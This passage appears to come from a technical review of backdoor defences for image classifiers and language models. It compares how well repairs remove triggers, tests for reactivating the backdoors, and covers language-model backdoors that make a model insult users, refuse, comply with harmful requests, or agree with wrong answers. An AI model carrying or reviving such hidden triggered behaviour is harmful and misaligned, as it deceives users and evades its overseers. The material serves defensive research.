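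Results from another laboratory fit this account. When Iwahana and colleagues tested the same repairs on CIFAR-10, SAU and FT-SAM again worked well, with average ASRs of 1.14% and 2.02%. FST left an average ASR of 39.93%. The BadNets patch still worked on every picture after FST, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found that FST reduced its success to 1.46%. The two teams used different software and slightly different networks, so the cause is unclear, but a repair that leaves the internal response in place could well be sensitive to such differences.

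Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the coefficient predicts how easily an attacker can reactivate the backdoor. For each attack, they correlated the coefficient across repairs with the success rate of a reactivation attack that uses the model's weights. The correlation was strong in most cases, and they conclude that the coefficient can indicate how secure a repaired model is.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because each correlation rests on only six points, one per repair. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A single repair can also determine the result. Against the Input-Aware attack, for example, reactivation succeeded on 22% of pictures after I-BAU and on 85% to 96% after the other five repairs. For the BadNets patch, the six rates were within five percentage points of each other, so a correlation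 would depend on very small differences.

Some of the points may also provide no evidence about hidden backdoors. For four of the seven attacks, the ASR was the same to two decimal places before and after Neural Cleanse, probably because the method found no trigger and left the model unchanged. An unchanged model has a coefficient of exactly 1 and a working backdoor, so including such models raises the correlation without showing that the coefficient can detect a backdoor that the ASR misses.

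### Weak points of the coefficient

Calculating the coefficient requires the trigger, the backdoored model and a clean model, which are normally available together only in a laboratory. A defender therefore cannot train a model to lower the coefficient.

The result also depends on which clean model the tester uses. If another clean model had an *S*<sub>C</sub> of 0.60 in layer 2 instead of 0.40, the layer's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.63, even though the repaired model had not changed. Small errors change the score most when *S*<sub>C</sub> is high. In layer 1, lowering *S*<sub>D</sub> from 0.98 to 0.96 would lower the score from 0.80 to 0.60. Testers can estimate these effects by repeating the calculation with several clean models trained from different seeds.

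Another problem with a separately trained clean model is that its neuron number 17 has no particular connection with neuron number 17 in the backdoored model, because training from different random weights gives neurons different roles. CKA ignores the order of the neurons within a group, but Zhu and colleagues choose the group by position, so the group is more or less arbitrary in the clean model. That tends to lower *S*<sub>C</sub>, which raises the coefficient. The repaired model, by contrast, started from the backdoored model's weights, and most of its neurons probably still have their old roles. Even a repair that removed the backdoor and changed little else could therefore get a high score. Calculating the same coefficient for neurons that do not respond to the trigger would help detect this. If they score just as high, the resemblance comes from the shared starting weights.

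CKA's most serious limitation here is that it subtracts each neuron's average activation. Suppose a neuron in the backdoored model has activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three ordinary pictures and 6, 7 and 8 when they carry the patch. After a perfect repair, its activations on the patched pictures are 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the average gives −1, 0 and 1 for both models, so CKA is 1 even though the repair removed the response to the patch. Comparing only triggered pictures therefore can't detect a trigger that changes a neuron's activation by the same amount on every picture. In real networks the response varies between pictures, so CKA can pick up part of it. Zhu and colleagues also displayed the activations of the last four convolutional layers, where the trigger-related neurons were strongly active in both the repaired and backdoored models. Calculating TAC in the repaired model would measure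 the remaining response more directly.

A few unusual pictures can also dominate CKA. For example, if a single neuron's activations on four pictures are 1, 1, 3 and 3 in one model and 1, 3, 1 and 3 in the other, they are uncorrelated and CKA is 0. Adding a fifth picture with an activation of 20 in both models raises CKA to 0.97.

Using too few pictures also inflates CKA. For two tables of unrelated random numbers with *n* rows and *p* columns, CKA is about *p* / (*p* + *n*). A neuron in an early layer of an image network produces a grid of activations, for example 32 by 32, so nine such neurons on 1,000 pictures would make a table with 1,000 rows and 9,216 columns. Two tables of random numbers that size would have a CKA of about 0.90. The inflation is usually smaller for real activations because they are strongly related to one another. Corrected versions of CKA exist. The rescaling removes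 some of the inflation but leaves a small denominator that magnifies errors.

Even a perfect measure of similarity would not show that the neurons cause the attacker's output. In the opening example, the neuron responds to the patch after the repair just as it did before, but does not affect the label. To test for an effect, a tester has to intervene, for example by switching off the neurons and measuring the ASR again.

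### Estimating the response without the trigger

Iwahana and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind as part of a method for defenders who don't have the trigger. These defenders can't calculate TAC, so they need another way to choose which neurons to repair. Fine-Pruning chooses neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, and ANP chooses neurons that are sensitive to deliberate disturbances. Iwahana and colleagues report that the neurons chosen by these methods often differ from those with a high TAC.

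Their alternative estimates TAC in the last hidden layer, just before the class scores, from clean pictures alone. For each class *k*, they look for the smallest shift *s* in the activations that would make the model assign every clean picture to that class. Let *h*<sub>i</sub> be the activations for picture *i* and *w*<sub>k</sub> the weights that produce the score of class *k*. The calculation, which leaves out the constant added to each score, is:

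minimize ½‖*s*‖<sup>2</sup>, subject to (*w*<sub>k</sub> − *w*<sub>j</sub>) · (*h*<sub>i</sub> + *s*) ≥ 0 for every picture *i* and every other class *j*

After the shift, the score of class *k* must be at least as high as every other score on every picture, so for each competing class, only the picture where class *k* is furthest behind matters. If class 0 is 2, 3 and 5 points behind class 4 on three pictures, a shift that closes the gap of 5 also closes the others.

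Iwahana and colleagues reason that attackers keep triggers small to hide them, so the shift inside the network should also be small. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a small patch can cause a large change in activations, but on CIFAR-10 the estimated shifts closely matched the true TAC values.

The target class also needed an unusually small shift. The team calculated how many standard deviations the size of each class's shift was from the average over classes. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is −3. For six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the target class was between −2.35 and −2.92, and no other class was below −0.55. In a clean model, the lowest value was −1.48. A tester could repeat this calculation after a repair and check whether the target class still stands out.

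Iwahana and colleagues then used their estimate to prune neurons, with a pruning ratio of 20%. In a separate test, they also fine-tuned the pruned model on clean pictures. The table shows the ASR at each stage. Trojan is another attack that pastes a small image onto the picture. The averages cover six attacks.

| Dataset and attack | Before | After pruning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
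| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100.00% | 37.74% | 100.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 100.00% | 69.89% | 97.86% |
| CIFAR-10, average | 99.71% | 46.02% | 47.87% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 100.00% | 0.30% | 98.81% |
| GTSRB, average | 98.95% | 34.95% | 58.66% |

The ASR fell, so the pruned neurons did contribute to the backdoor. But on average the backdoor still worked on more than a third of pictures, so other neurons must also have carried the response, or the estimate missed some of the important ones. For the GTSRB patch, the ASR fell to 0.30%, which would normally count as a successful repair, yet fine-tuning on clean pictures, with no trigger in them, almost completely restored the backdoor. The earlier layers had probably kept responding to the patch, and fine-tuning gave that response a new route to the output.

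Iwahana and colleagues got much better results by fine-tuning the model to give correct labels even when they added the estimated shift to its activations. The average attack success rate was 2.43% on CIFAR-10 and 2.39% on GTSRB. If the target class no longer stands out after this repair, that would be weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the fine-tuning directly counteracts the shift that the test measures.

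### Consistency between layers in language models

Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *CROW*, look for a trigger's internal effect in language models by comparing neighbouring layers of the same model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer turns every token into a list of numbers called a hidden state. In a clean model, the hidden state usually changes only gradually from one layer to the next. Min and colleagues measure the change in layer *l* with cosine similarity, averaged over the *T* tokens in the text:

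change in layer *l* = (1/*T*) Σ (1 − cos(*H*<sub>t</sub><sup>(l)</sup>, *H*<sub>t</sub><sup>(l−1)</sup>))

*H*<sub>t</sub><sup>(l)</sup> is the hidden state of token *t* in layer *l*. The average over the layers is 0 if each token's hidden state points in the same direction in every layer, and it rises as the direction varies more between layers.

Min and colleagues compared a clean and a backdoored version of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on prompts with and without the trigger. One backdoor made the model insult the user, and another made it refuse to answer. The clean model's layers stayed consistent, but the backdoored model showed large disruptions in its early and middle layers. They explain this as a small disturbance that grows as it passes through the network. A disturbance that grew by 20% at each of 32 layers would end up about 340 times as large.

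The repair method CROW fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples, slightly disturbing the input and penalizing inconsistency between layers. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the insult backdoor from 65.00% to 0.53%, and that of the refusal backdoor from 94.50% to 19.63%, or below 3% with a stronger penalty. The trigger's largest disruption had appeared between the input and the first layer, but a version of the repair that only kept the disturbed input close to the original left the refusal backdoor with an ASR of 98.00%. A repair may therefore have to change more than the place where a trigger's effect is most visible.

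Min and colleagues show this four-way comparison for clean and backdoored models, but a tester who knows the trigger could extend it to a repaired one. Suppose the average change between layers is as follows:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the trigger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Backdoored | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Repaired | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The repaired model is more consistent than before on both kinds of prompt. But the trigger still adds 0.06, compared with 0.01 in the clean model, so most of the internal response remains even if the model no longer insults anyone. The tester should also try a harmless phrase of the same length, since any unexpected phrase may disturb the layers a little.

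Averaging over tokens can hide a response that affects only a few of them. If a trigger raises the change by 0.5 for each of two tokens in a prompt of 100, the average rises by only 0.01. It is therefore better to examine the trigger's tokens and the tokens after it separately.

A difference close to zero would show that the trigger no longer disturbs the layers in this way. CROW's training is partly meant to produce that result, so after CROW it needs support from a measure that the training did not target, such as TAC. Min and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the method might build a backdoor that disrupts the layers less or takes a different route through the network.

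## Trying to bring the backdoor back

If a repaired model still responds to the trigger internally, a small change to the model or the trigger may be enough to make it give the target label again. Testers can make such a change and measure how far the attack success rate (ASR) rises. In a relearning test, they briefly retrain the model on a few triggered pictures. In a reactivation test, they leave the model unchanged and search for a variant of the trigger that works. Testers also have to run the same test on a clean model, because it too can learn a trigger or be fooled by a carefully chosen pattern.

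| Test | What the tester has | What changes | What the tester measures | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning | the weights and a few triggered pictures | the model | ASR of the original trigger after retraining | the same retraining of a clean model |
| White-box reactivation | the weights and triggered pictures | the trigger | ASR of the variant found | the same search on a clean model |
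| Query-based reactivation | the model's scores for any picture sent to it, and triggered pictures | the trigger | ASR of the variant found | the same search on a clean model, with as many queries |
| Transfer reactivation | other repaired models and triggered pictures | the trigger | ASR of the variant on a model not used in the search | the same variant on a clean model |

### Retraining on a few triggered pictures

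Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, retrained repaired CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures for five epochs (passes through the data). (This is a different Min from the first author of the CROW study.) Almost all the pictures were ordinary and correctly labeled, which kept clean accuracy from falling. The other 1 to 10, depending on the attack, carried the trigger and the target label. A model that never had the backdoor should learn little from so few examples, so if a repaired model's ASR jumps, the model has probably kept something that makes the backdoor easy to relearn.

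The test works only if the number of triggered pictures is small enough. Min and colleagues found that 10 pictures with the BadNets patch raised a clean model's ASR significantly, so they used 5. They used 1 picture for Blended, 2 for a clean-label attack named LC, and 10 for SSBA, whose faint trigger differs from picture to picture. A tester with a new trigger would have to find a small enough number by retraining clean models on different numbers of triggered pictures.

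As a second control, they repaired the backdoored model using the true trigger. They added the trigger to a tenth of the defender's clean pictures, kept the correct labels and fine-tuned the model on the result. An ordinary defender can't do this, but it shows whether a model that once had the backdoor can pass the test. If this model relearned the backdoor at once, a high score might only mean that a model had seen the trigger before.

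The table gives the paper's results for one network design, ResNet-18, with 5% of the training data poisoned. BTI is a repair that reconstructs the trigger, and Path-Aware Minimization is the paper's own repair, described below.

| Model | Average ASR before retraining | BadNets, after | Blended, after | SSBA, after | LC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
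| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

Before retraining, ASR hardly distinguishes these models, and FST and the clean model have the same average. After retraining, the backdoor works on more than half of the pictures in every case for the five existing repairs, but on less than 10% for the two controls. Across all the datasets and network designs that Min and colleagues tested, ASR after retraining averaged about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST.

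These averages include some much weaker recoveries. After I-BAU, the ASR of the BadNets patch returned to 100% on ResNet-18 and 91.4% on DenseNet-161, but only to 17.9% on ResNet-50. When the attacker had poisoned just 1% of the training data, the ASR of a Blended backdoor reached only 0.8% when a model repaired with ANP was retrained, below the 2.8% of a clean model. In the same setting, retraining brought the ASR back to 99.9% after FST, so the test could detect this backdoor. ANP may have removed it more thoroughly, or one triggered picture may not have been enough to bring it back.

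The ASR on the BadNets patch reached 100% after all five repairs, so we can't use it to rank them. A tester could record the ASR after every epoch, or after every few pictures, to see which model relearns the backdoor fastest.

A low score is also hard to interpret when the repair used triggered pictures. Repair with the true trigger teaches the model to answer correctly despite it, so the model may resist relearning the backdoor even if part of the old mechanism remains. On Blended, the model repaired this way ended at 4.9%, lower than the 8.1% of the clean model, which had never learned to ignore the trigger.

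An attacker usually can't retrain a model that someone else is running, so a high relearning score doesn't mean the attacker can use the backdoor today. But people often fine-tune the models they download. The GTSRB patch from the previous section came back after fine-tuning on clean pictures alone. This is stronger evidence of a surviving backdoor than relearning from triggered examples, because the clean pictures couldn't have taught the model the trigger.

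### Paths between the models' weights

Why does repair with the true trigger hold up when the other repairs don't? Min and colleagues looked for the answer in the weights. A repaired model normally has the same structure as the backdoored one, so a tester can blend the two, weight by weight. If *W*<sub>0</sub> stands for the backdoored model's weights and *W*<sub>1</sub> for the repaired model's, the blends are:

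*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)*W*<sub>0</sub> + *tW*<sub>1</sub>, with *t* between 0 and 1

The blended model is the backdoored model at *t* = 0 and the repaired one at *t* = 1. The blends in between form a straight path, and the tester measures the attack success rate (ASR) at several points along it.

The neuron from the previous section had a weight of 3 for class 0, and its activation rose by 5 when the patch appeared. Suppose one repair changes the weight to 0 and another changes it to −6. The patch no longer favours class 0 in either repaired model, but the two models behave differently along the path back to the backdoored model. Halfway along, the weight is 1.5 with the first repair, so the patch again raises the score of class 0, by 7.5. With the second repair the weight is −1.5, so the patch lowers the score. The weight becomes positive again only when more than two thirds of the blend comes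 from the backdoored model.

The experiments showed a similar difference. With the existing repairs, ASR tended to rise above 20% once about half of the blend came from the backdoored model. With the true-trigger repair, ASR was still at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the existing repairs stop too early, at weights that give a low ASR but are still close to those of the backdoored model. A little retraining can then bring the backdoor back.

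They also describe the backdoored and repaired models as lying in separate regions, because the backdoor stops working somewhere on the path between them. This had to happen, since the ASR is high at one end and low at the other, so only the point where it changes is informative. The ASR stayed low everywhere on the paths between the model repaired with the true trigger and the other repaired models, although these models differ greatly in how quickly they relearn the backdoor.

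Clean accuracy hardly changed along the path from the backdoored to the repaired model, so it can't show how far a repair has got. A tester who has both models and the trigger can measure the repair's progress without retraining. The method doesn't work with a separately trained clean model, because its neurons have different roles, so averaging the two models' weights would usually produce a useless network.

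The path account is plausible, but it doesn't fully explain relearning, because retraining need not move the weights along the straight line back to the backdoored model. A repair that pushes the model further along this line tests the idea better.

### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed such a repair, named Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). The defender doesn't have the real trigger, so PAM uses triggers reconstructed by BTI, together with clean pictures. If *W* stands for the current weights, each training step first calculates a blend slightly closer to the backdoored model:

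*W* + ρ(*W*<sub>0</sub> − *W*) / ‖*W*<sub>0</sub> − *W*‖

Because the difference is divided by its length, ρ alone sets the size of the step. PAM then computes the change that would improve the blended model's answers and applies it to *W*. The backdoor is usually more active in the blended model than in the current one, so the correction is larger than in ordinary fine-tuning.

The table gives averages over three or four attacks, again with 5% of the training data poisoned. All figures are percentages.

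| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy before and after PAM | ASR after PAM | ASR after PAM and retraining | Clean model after the same retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.57, 92.68 | 2.24 | 4.55 | 2.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.14, 92.38 | 1.23 | 4.97 | 3.79 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 89.60, 87.76 | 1.43 | 4.52 | 3.12 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 78.83, 75.56 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
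| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 73.10, 68.23 | 1.56 | 7.48 | 1.36 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PAM models ended within two percentage points of clean ones. Min and colleagues report an average ASR below 4.5% across the three datasets, but the average on Tiny ImageNet was 7.48%, and the SSBA backdoor there returned to 14.26%, compared with 2.72% for the clean model. They also report a clean accuracy loss of around 2%, although on Tiny ImageNet it was almost 5 points.

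Varying ρ gives the clearest support for the path account. On a Blended backdoor in CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 lowered the ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 10.1%, 2.7% and 0.3%. Clean accuracy before retraining fell from 94.0% to 92.0% over the same range, so a stronger push along the path makes the backdoor harder to relearn but leaves the model slightly less accurate on clean data.

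BTI's reconstructed triggers don't explain the improvement on their own, since BTI without the path step failed the relearning test. Combining the triggers with FT-SAM didn't help either. FT-SAM also computes its corrections at slightly shifted weights, but it doesn't shift them towards the backdoored model. Models treated with this combination had an ASR between 92% and 100% after retraining, for all four attacks.

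The PAM results are somewhat optimistic because the ρ settings on CIFAR-10 depend on the attack, which a defender doesn't know. Min and colleagues set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and LC. They suggest raising ρ only as long as clean accuracy, which a defender can check, stays above a chosen level, such as 92%.

### Searching for a variant of the trigger

Zhu and colleagues kept the repaired models fixed and varied the trigger, as an attacker would have to if someone else were running the model. They searched for one faint pattern to lay over every triggered picture. Their white-box and query-based searches both used 1,000 triggered pictures. The query-based search could send the model up to 10,000 versions of each picture and read the scores.

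Their transfer test assumes that the attacker can do neither but can imitate the defender by repairing copies of the backdoored model. They split six repair methods into two groups of three, searched for a pattern that worked on the models repaired with one group, and tried it on the models repaired with the other. The table shows the average ASR over seven attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The average was 98.3% before any repair.

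| Repair | Original trigger | White-box search | Query-based search | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% | 99.2% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% | 99.5% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% | 85.2% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% | 84.8% (doubtful) |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% | 80.6% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% | 70.3% |

The transfer figure for FT-SAM is doubtful because all seven of its results are identical to the white-box results for I-BAU. One column was probably copied by mistake. The error is more likely in the transfer column, because I-BAU's unusually low white-box result on the Input-Aware attack (21.8%) is close to the query-based result for the same model (19.6%).

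Neural Cleanse left four of the seven backdoors untouched, so its high averages are weak evidence about reactivation. On the other three, the white-box search succeeded on 94.7% of pictures and the query-based search on 42.6%.

For Neural Cleanse and NAD, the transfer results are higher than the white-box results, although the transfer search never used the models it was tested on. More access to a model can't make a good search worse, so the difference probably comes from the set-up. The transfer search had five times as many triggered pictures, and Zhu and colleagues limited the total size of its pattern instead of the change to each pixel.

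The query-based search sometimes did worse than the original trigger. After NAD, the LF attack still succeeded on 75.5% of pictures with its original trigger, but on only 17.0% with the variant the search found. A low query-based score can therefore reflect a poor search. A tester should always include the unchanged trigger among the variants and report the best result.

Random noise can also weaken the search without changing the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues tested a defense that adds noise to every input image. With FST, raising the noise from 1% to 5% of the pixel range lowered the reactivation rate from 82.2% to 58.2%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 67.2%.

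### Subtracting what a clean model does

Clean models also give the target label for many of these patterns, which researchers call adversarial vulnerability. The table shows how large this vulnerability was in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, averaged over their attacks and, for the repaired models, also over their repairs.

| Dataset and network | White-box, clean | White-box, repaired | Excess | Query-based, clean | Query-based, repaired | Excess |
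|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 | 56.98% | 59.93% | 2.95 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 | 43.60% | 51.04% | 7.44 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 | 50.87% | 61.81% | 10.94 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 | 14.02% | 40.81% | 26.79 |

The evidence for a revived backdoor is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, because the white-box excess is more than three times as large. Judging by raw success rates alone, backdoors would seem easiest to revive on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, so testers should report the excess, with the two rates beside it.

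The query-based excess on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 is so small that it may not come from revived backdoors. The average also includes models on which the repair had failed and the original trigger still worked. The repair had lowered the ASR to 10% or less in 32 of the 42 combinations of attack and repair. In those 32, the query-based search succeeded on an average of 55.5% of pictures, slightly less than on clean models, while the white-box search averaged 92.1%, 7 points more than on clean models. This comparison is rough because the 32 combinations don't represent the seven attacks equally, but it gives no sign that a query-based attacker gained anything from the old backdoors.

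Results for individual repairs differ more. In the query-based search, FT-SAM models were 18 points above the clean average and SAU models were 14 points below it. SAU resembles adversarial training, so it probably makes a model harder to fool with any pattern. The low SAU score could mean that the backdoor is gone, or that a weakened backdoor remains in a model that is otherwise more robust than a clean one. To find out which, a tester could also run SAU on a clean model and use the result as the baseline.

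The excess also has a ceiling. If the clean model already gives the target label on 85% of pictures, the repaired model can exceed it by at most 15 points. With *r* for the repaired model's rate and *c* for the clean model's, the share of the possible excess is:

(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

For the white-box search, this value is 0.59 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 0.52 on Tiny ImageNet, so the two results are closer by this measure than by their excesses of 9 and 31 points. For the query-based search, the values are 0.07 and 0.31.

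A better remedy is to make the search harder by tightening the limit on how much a pattern can change the picture. Zhu and colleagues found that patterns rarely succeeded under a very tight limit, but approached 100% success on every repaired model under a generous one. When the limit is that generous, the test can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. A tester should try several limits on the clean and repaired models and look for one where the clean model rarely gives the target label but the repaired model often does.

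Even a large excess could have another cause, because a repair that fine-tunes a model on a small set of pictures might make it easier to fool in general. The tester can check this by searching for patterns that make the model choose each of the other classes. If class 3 is as easy to reach as class 0, the repaired model is fragile. If only class 0 is easy to reach, and only when the pictures contain the trigger, the old backdoor is the more likely explanation.

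Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text. After a repair named CleanCLIP, ASR averaged 26.8% over four attacks. The white-box search raised it to 80.5% and the transfer search to 70.2%. Their summary of clean-model results covers only the image classifiers in the table above, so much of these two figures may come from vulnerability that a clean model would also have.

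### Looking for patterns that fail on a clean model

Min and colleagues tried to exclude ordinary vulnerability during the search itself. Their Query-based Reactivation Attack first uses the relearning test to produce a retrained copy of the repaired model in which the backdoor works again. They then train a small network to add a faint pattern to each picture, so that the repaired model gives the same scores as the retrained copy gives without the pattern. The pattern is meant to have the same effect on the scores as retraining the weights.

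Their first version also worked on clean models, which suggested that it had found ordinary adversarial patterns. They therefore added a penalty for patterns that made a reference model give a wrong answer. Because a clean model may not be available, they used the model repaired with the true trigger as the reference.

The results of such a test can be compared with what each explanation predicts:

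| Where the tester adds the pattern | If it revives the backdoor | If it exploits ordinary vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures, repaired model | target label | target label |
| Pictures without the trigger, repaired model | correct label | often the target label |
| Triggered pictures, clean model | correct label | often the target label |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the patterns raised the ASR of repaired models by 66.13 percentage points on average. They rarely produced the target label on pictures without the trigger or on clean models. A revived backdoor would produce these results, and Min and colleagues conclude that the patterns are not typical adversarial ones.

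Part of this separation comes from how the pattern network was trained. The network learned to leave the answers on ordinary pictures unchanged, and the penalty discouraged patterns that fool a model without a working backdoor. The training didn't use the clean model, so the low success on it is a real result. But adversarial patterns often work on one model and fail on another, and the penalty may have selected patterns of that kind. A stricter control would swap the models' roles by searching for patterns that give the target label on the clean model and fail on the repaired one. If that search succeeded just as often, a pattern that works on only one of the two models would not be evidence of a backdoor.

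The test is also harder to run than its name suggests. Using a finished pattern requires only sending a picture to the model, but preparing the pattern requires retraining the repaired model, which requires access to its weights. Min and colleagues also tried patterns prepared for one repair on models with other repairs, and the average ASR was 32.1%. That figure is closer to what an attacker without the repaired model's weights could expect, although the attacker would still have to know the backdoored model and imitate a repair.

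### Reactivation after pruning with an invertible mask

Later defence papers have begun to test whether the backdoor can be reactivated. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* introduces IMS, a pruning method that learns a mask and its inverse. The mask switches off the parts of the network that serve the backdoor. The inverse mask keeps those parts and switches off parts that serve the normal task, which helps the method reconstruct possible triggers and check that it has identified the right parts.

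With 100 clean pictures per class, IMS left a median ASR of 4.2% across the main experiments. For the reactivation test, the researchers used GTSRB models with two network designs and five attacks. They allowed unlimited queries and a separate pattern for each picture, and compared IMS with FT-SAM and SAU:

| Attack | Network | IMS | SAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ResNet | 61.4% | 0.4% | 58.5% |
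| BadNets | MobileNet | 78.2% | 44.1% | 58.0% |
| BPP | ResNet | 19.1% | 41.6% | 43.8% |
| BPP | MobileNet | 28.3% | 26.5% | 44.1% |
| Input-Aware | ResNet | 44.2% | 22.8% | 73.9% |
| Input-Aware | MobileNet | 37.9% | 22.9% | 51.0% |
| SSBA | ResNet | 98.2% | 70.7% | 84.3% |
| SSBA | MobileNet | 94.4% | 67.3% | 94.5% |
| WaNet | ResNet | 91.6% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| WaNet | MobileNet | 51.0% | 43.2% | 52.8% |
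| Average | | 60.4% | 40.3% | 61.1% |

After reactivation, the ASR for IMS was below 50% in four of the ten cases, although the accompanying text gives the figure as half. SAU had the lowest average ASR, as it did in the query-based search by Zhu and colleagues, but it didn't protect the correct answers much better than the other repairs. The paper's recovery score, for which 0 is ideal, averaged 0.67 for SAU and 0.69 for IMS. With SAU, more of the pictures were given a wrong label other than the target.

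These results rank the three repairs under one kind of search, but they include no clean model, so they don't show how much of the success came from the backdoors. The query-based search by Zhu and colleagues reached 50.9% on clean GTSRB models. Their search used different limits and patterns, so that figure can't be subtracted from these results. Still, it makes an average of 60% much less alarming, and an average of 40% could come entirely from ordinary vulnerability. The BPP results after IMS, 19.1% and 28.3%, might not exceed a clean model's. Rates above 90%, as with SSBA on both networks, are more likely to involve a surviving backdoor. Running the same search on a clean model of each design would show how much the backdoor contributed.

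## Language models, where the backdoor has no single wrong label

A language model writes free text, so an attacker can target a kind of behaviour instead of a fixed label. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that correctly answers questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" even when the user suggests a wrong answer. When the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested, such as Quito. The wrong answer differs between questions, so no single string identifies the attack, but a tester can still calculate an attack success rate (ASR) by counting how often the answer repeats the wrong suggestion.

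Many behaviours have no such simple check. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer every triggered request with the refusal "I am sorry. I can not help with that." After a repair, the model might write "We are sorry, we cannot assist" instead. A test that searches for the original sentence would count this as a removal, although the user still gets no help. The model might also produce nonsense, which is neither what the attacker wanted nor a recovery.

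Researchers therefore use different scoring rules for different behaviours. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, repaired models with backdoors that made them insult the user, refuse requests or insert a secret key into code. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors, some of which change the language or letter case of the text. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, studied jailbreak backdoors, which make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

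| Behaviour | Tested by | What counts as a success for the attack | How the count can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Kim and colleagues | a keyword such as "stupid" or "Negative" | counts a correct answer that calls a film review "Negative" |
| Refusal | Kim and colleagues | a keyword such as "sorry" or "will not" | counts a letter of apology that the user asked for |
| Secret key in code | Kim and colleagues | the exact line with the key | misses a key with one character changed |
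| Harmful answer | Iwahana and colleagues | no refusal keyword | counts nonsense, misses a harmful answer that opens with an apology |
| Lower-case text | Bouger and colleagues | only lower-case letters | misses a text with a single capital |

Whether a word in the model's output means the attack worked depends on the attacker's goal. For example, "sorry" is a sign of success for a refusal backdoor but of failure for a jailbreak backdoor.

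To estimate how often keywords match by accident, a tester can apply the same rule to prompts without the trigger. Kim and colleagues did this with 200 prompts of each kind. After their repair, an insult backdoor in Google's Gemma-3-4B had an ASR of 3.0%, but the keywords also matched 3.0% of the answers to prompts without the trigger, so the trigger no longer had a visible effect. In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a refusal backdoor still had an ASR of 15.5%, compared with 0.5% without the trigger, so it had partly survived.

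How a tester generates answers also affects whether the test detects a backdoor. Bouger and colleagues generated 25 tokens per answer, which was enough for their backdoors but would miss one that acts later in the text. Like Kim and colleagues, they used greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with the most probable token. Suppose a repaired model has a 40% chance of starting with a refusal and a 60% chance of starting normally. It would never refuse under greedy decoding, but many services choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and their users would see a refusal 40% of the time.

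### When the model refuses in other words

In 2026 one researcher measured how much difference the scoring rule can make. The researcher fine-tuned two models with about seven billion weights each, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, to reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever a prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". The researcher then reproduced two repairs from Backdoor Attribution, a method Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025.

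Both repairs start with a search for the attention heads that carry the backdoor. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that pass information from one token to another. For each head, the researcher took an ordinary prompt, replaced the head's activation with its average over triggered prompts, and measured how much more probable the refusal sentence became. The researcher then ranked the heads by this increase. One repair, head ablation, sets the output of the top heads to zero. The other adds up the top heads' average activations on triggered prompts to form a steering vector, then subtracts it from the activations in one layer.

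After head ablation switched off 32 heads in Llama, the attack still succeeded about 99% of the time when the researcher counted refusals in any wording. With exact matching, the ASR appeared to fall from 99.6% to 65.2% on 256 new prompts. Exact matching missed 58 answers that contained some variation of "We are sorry", as well as others that refused in different words.

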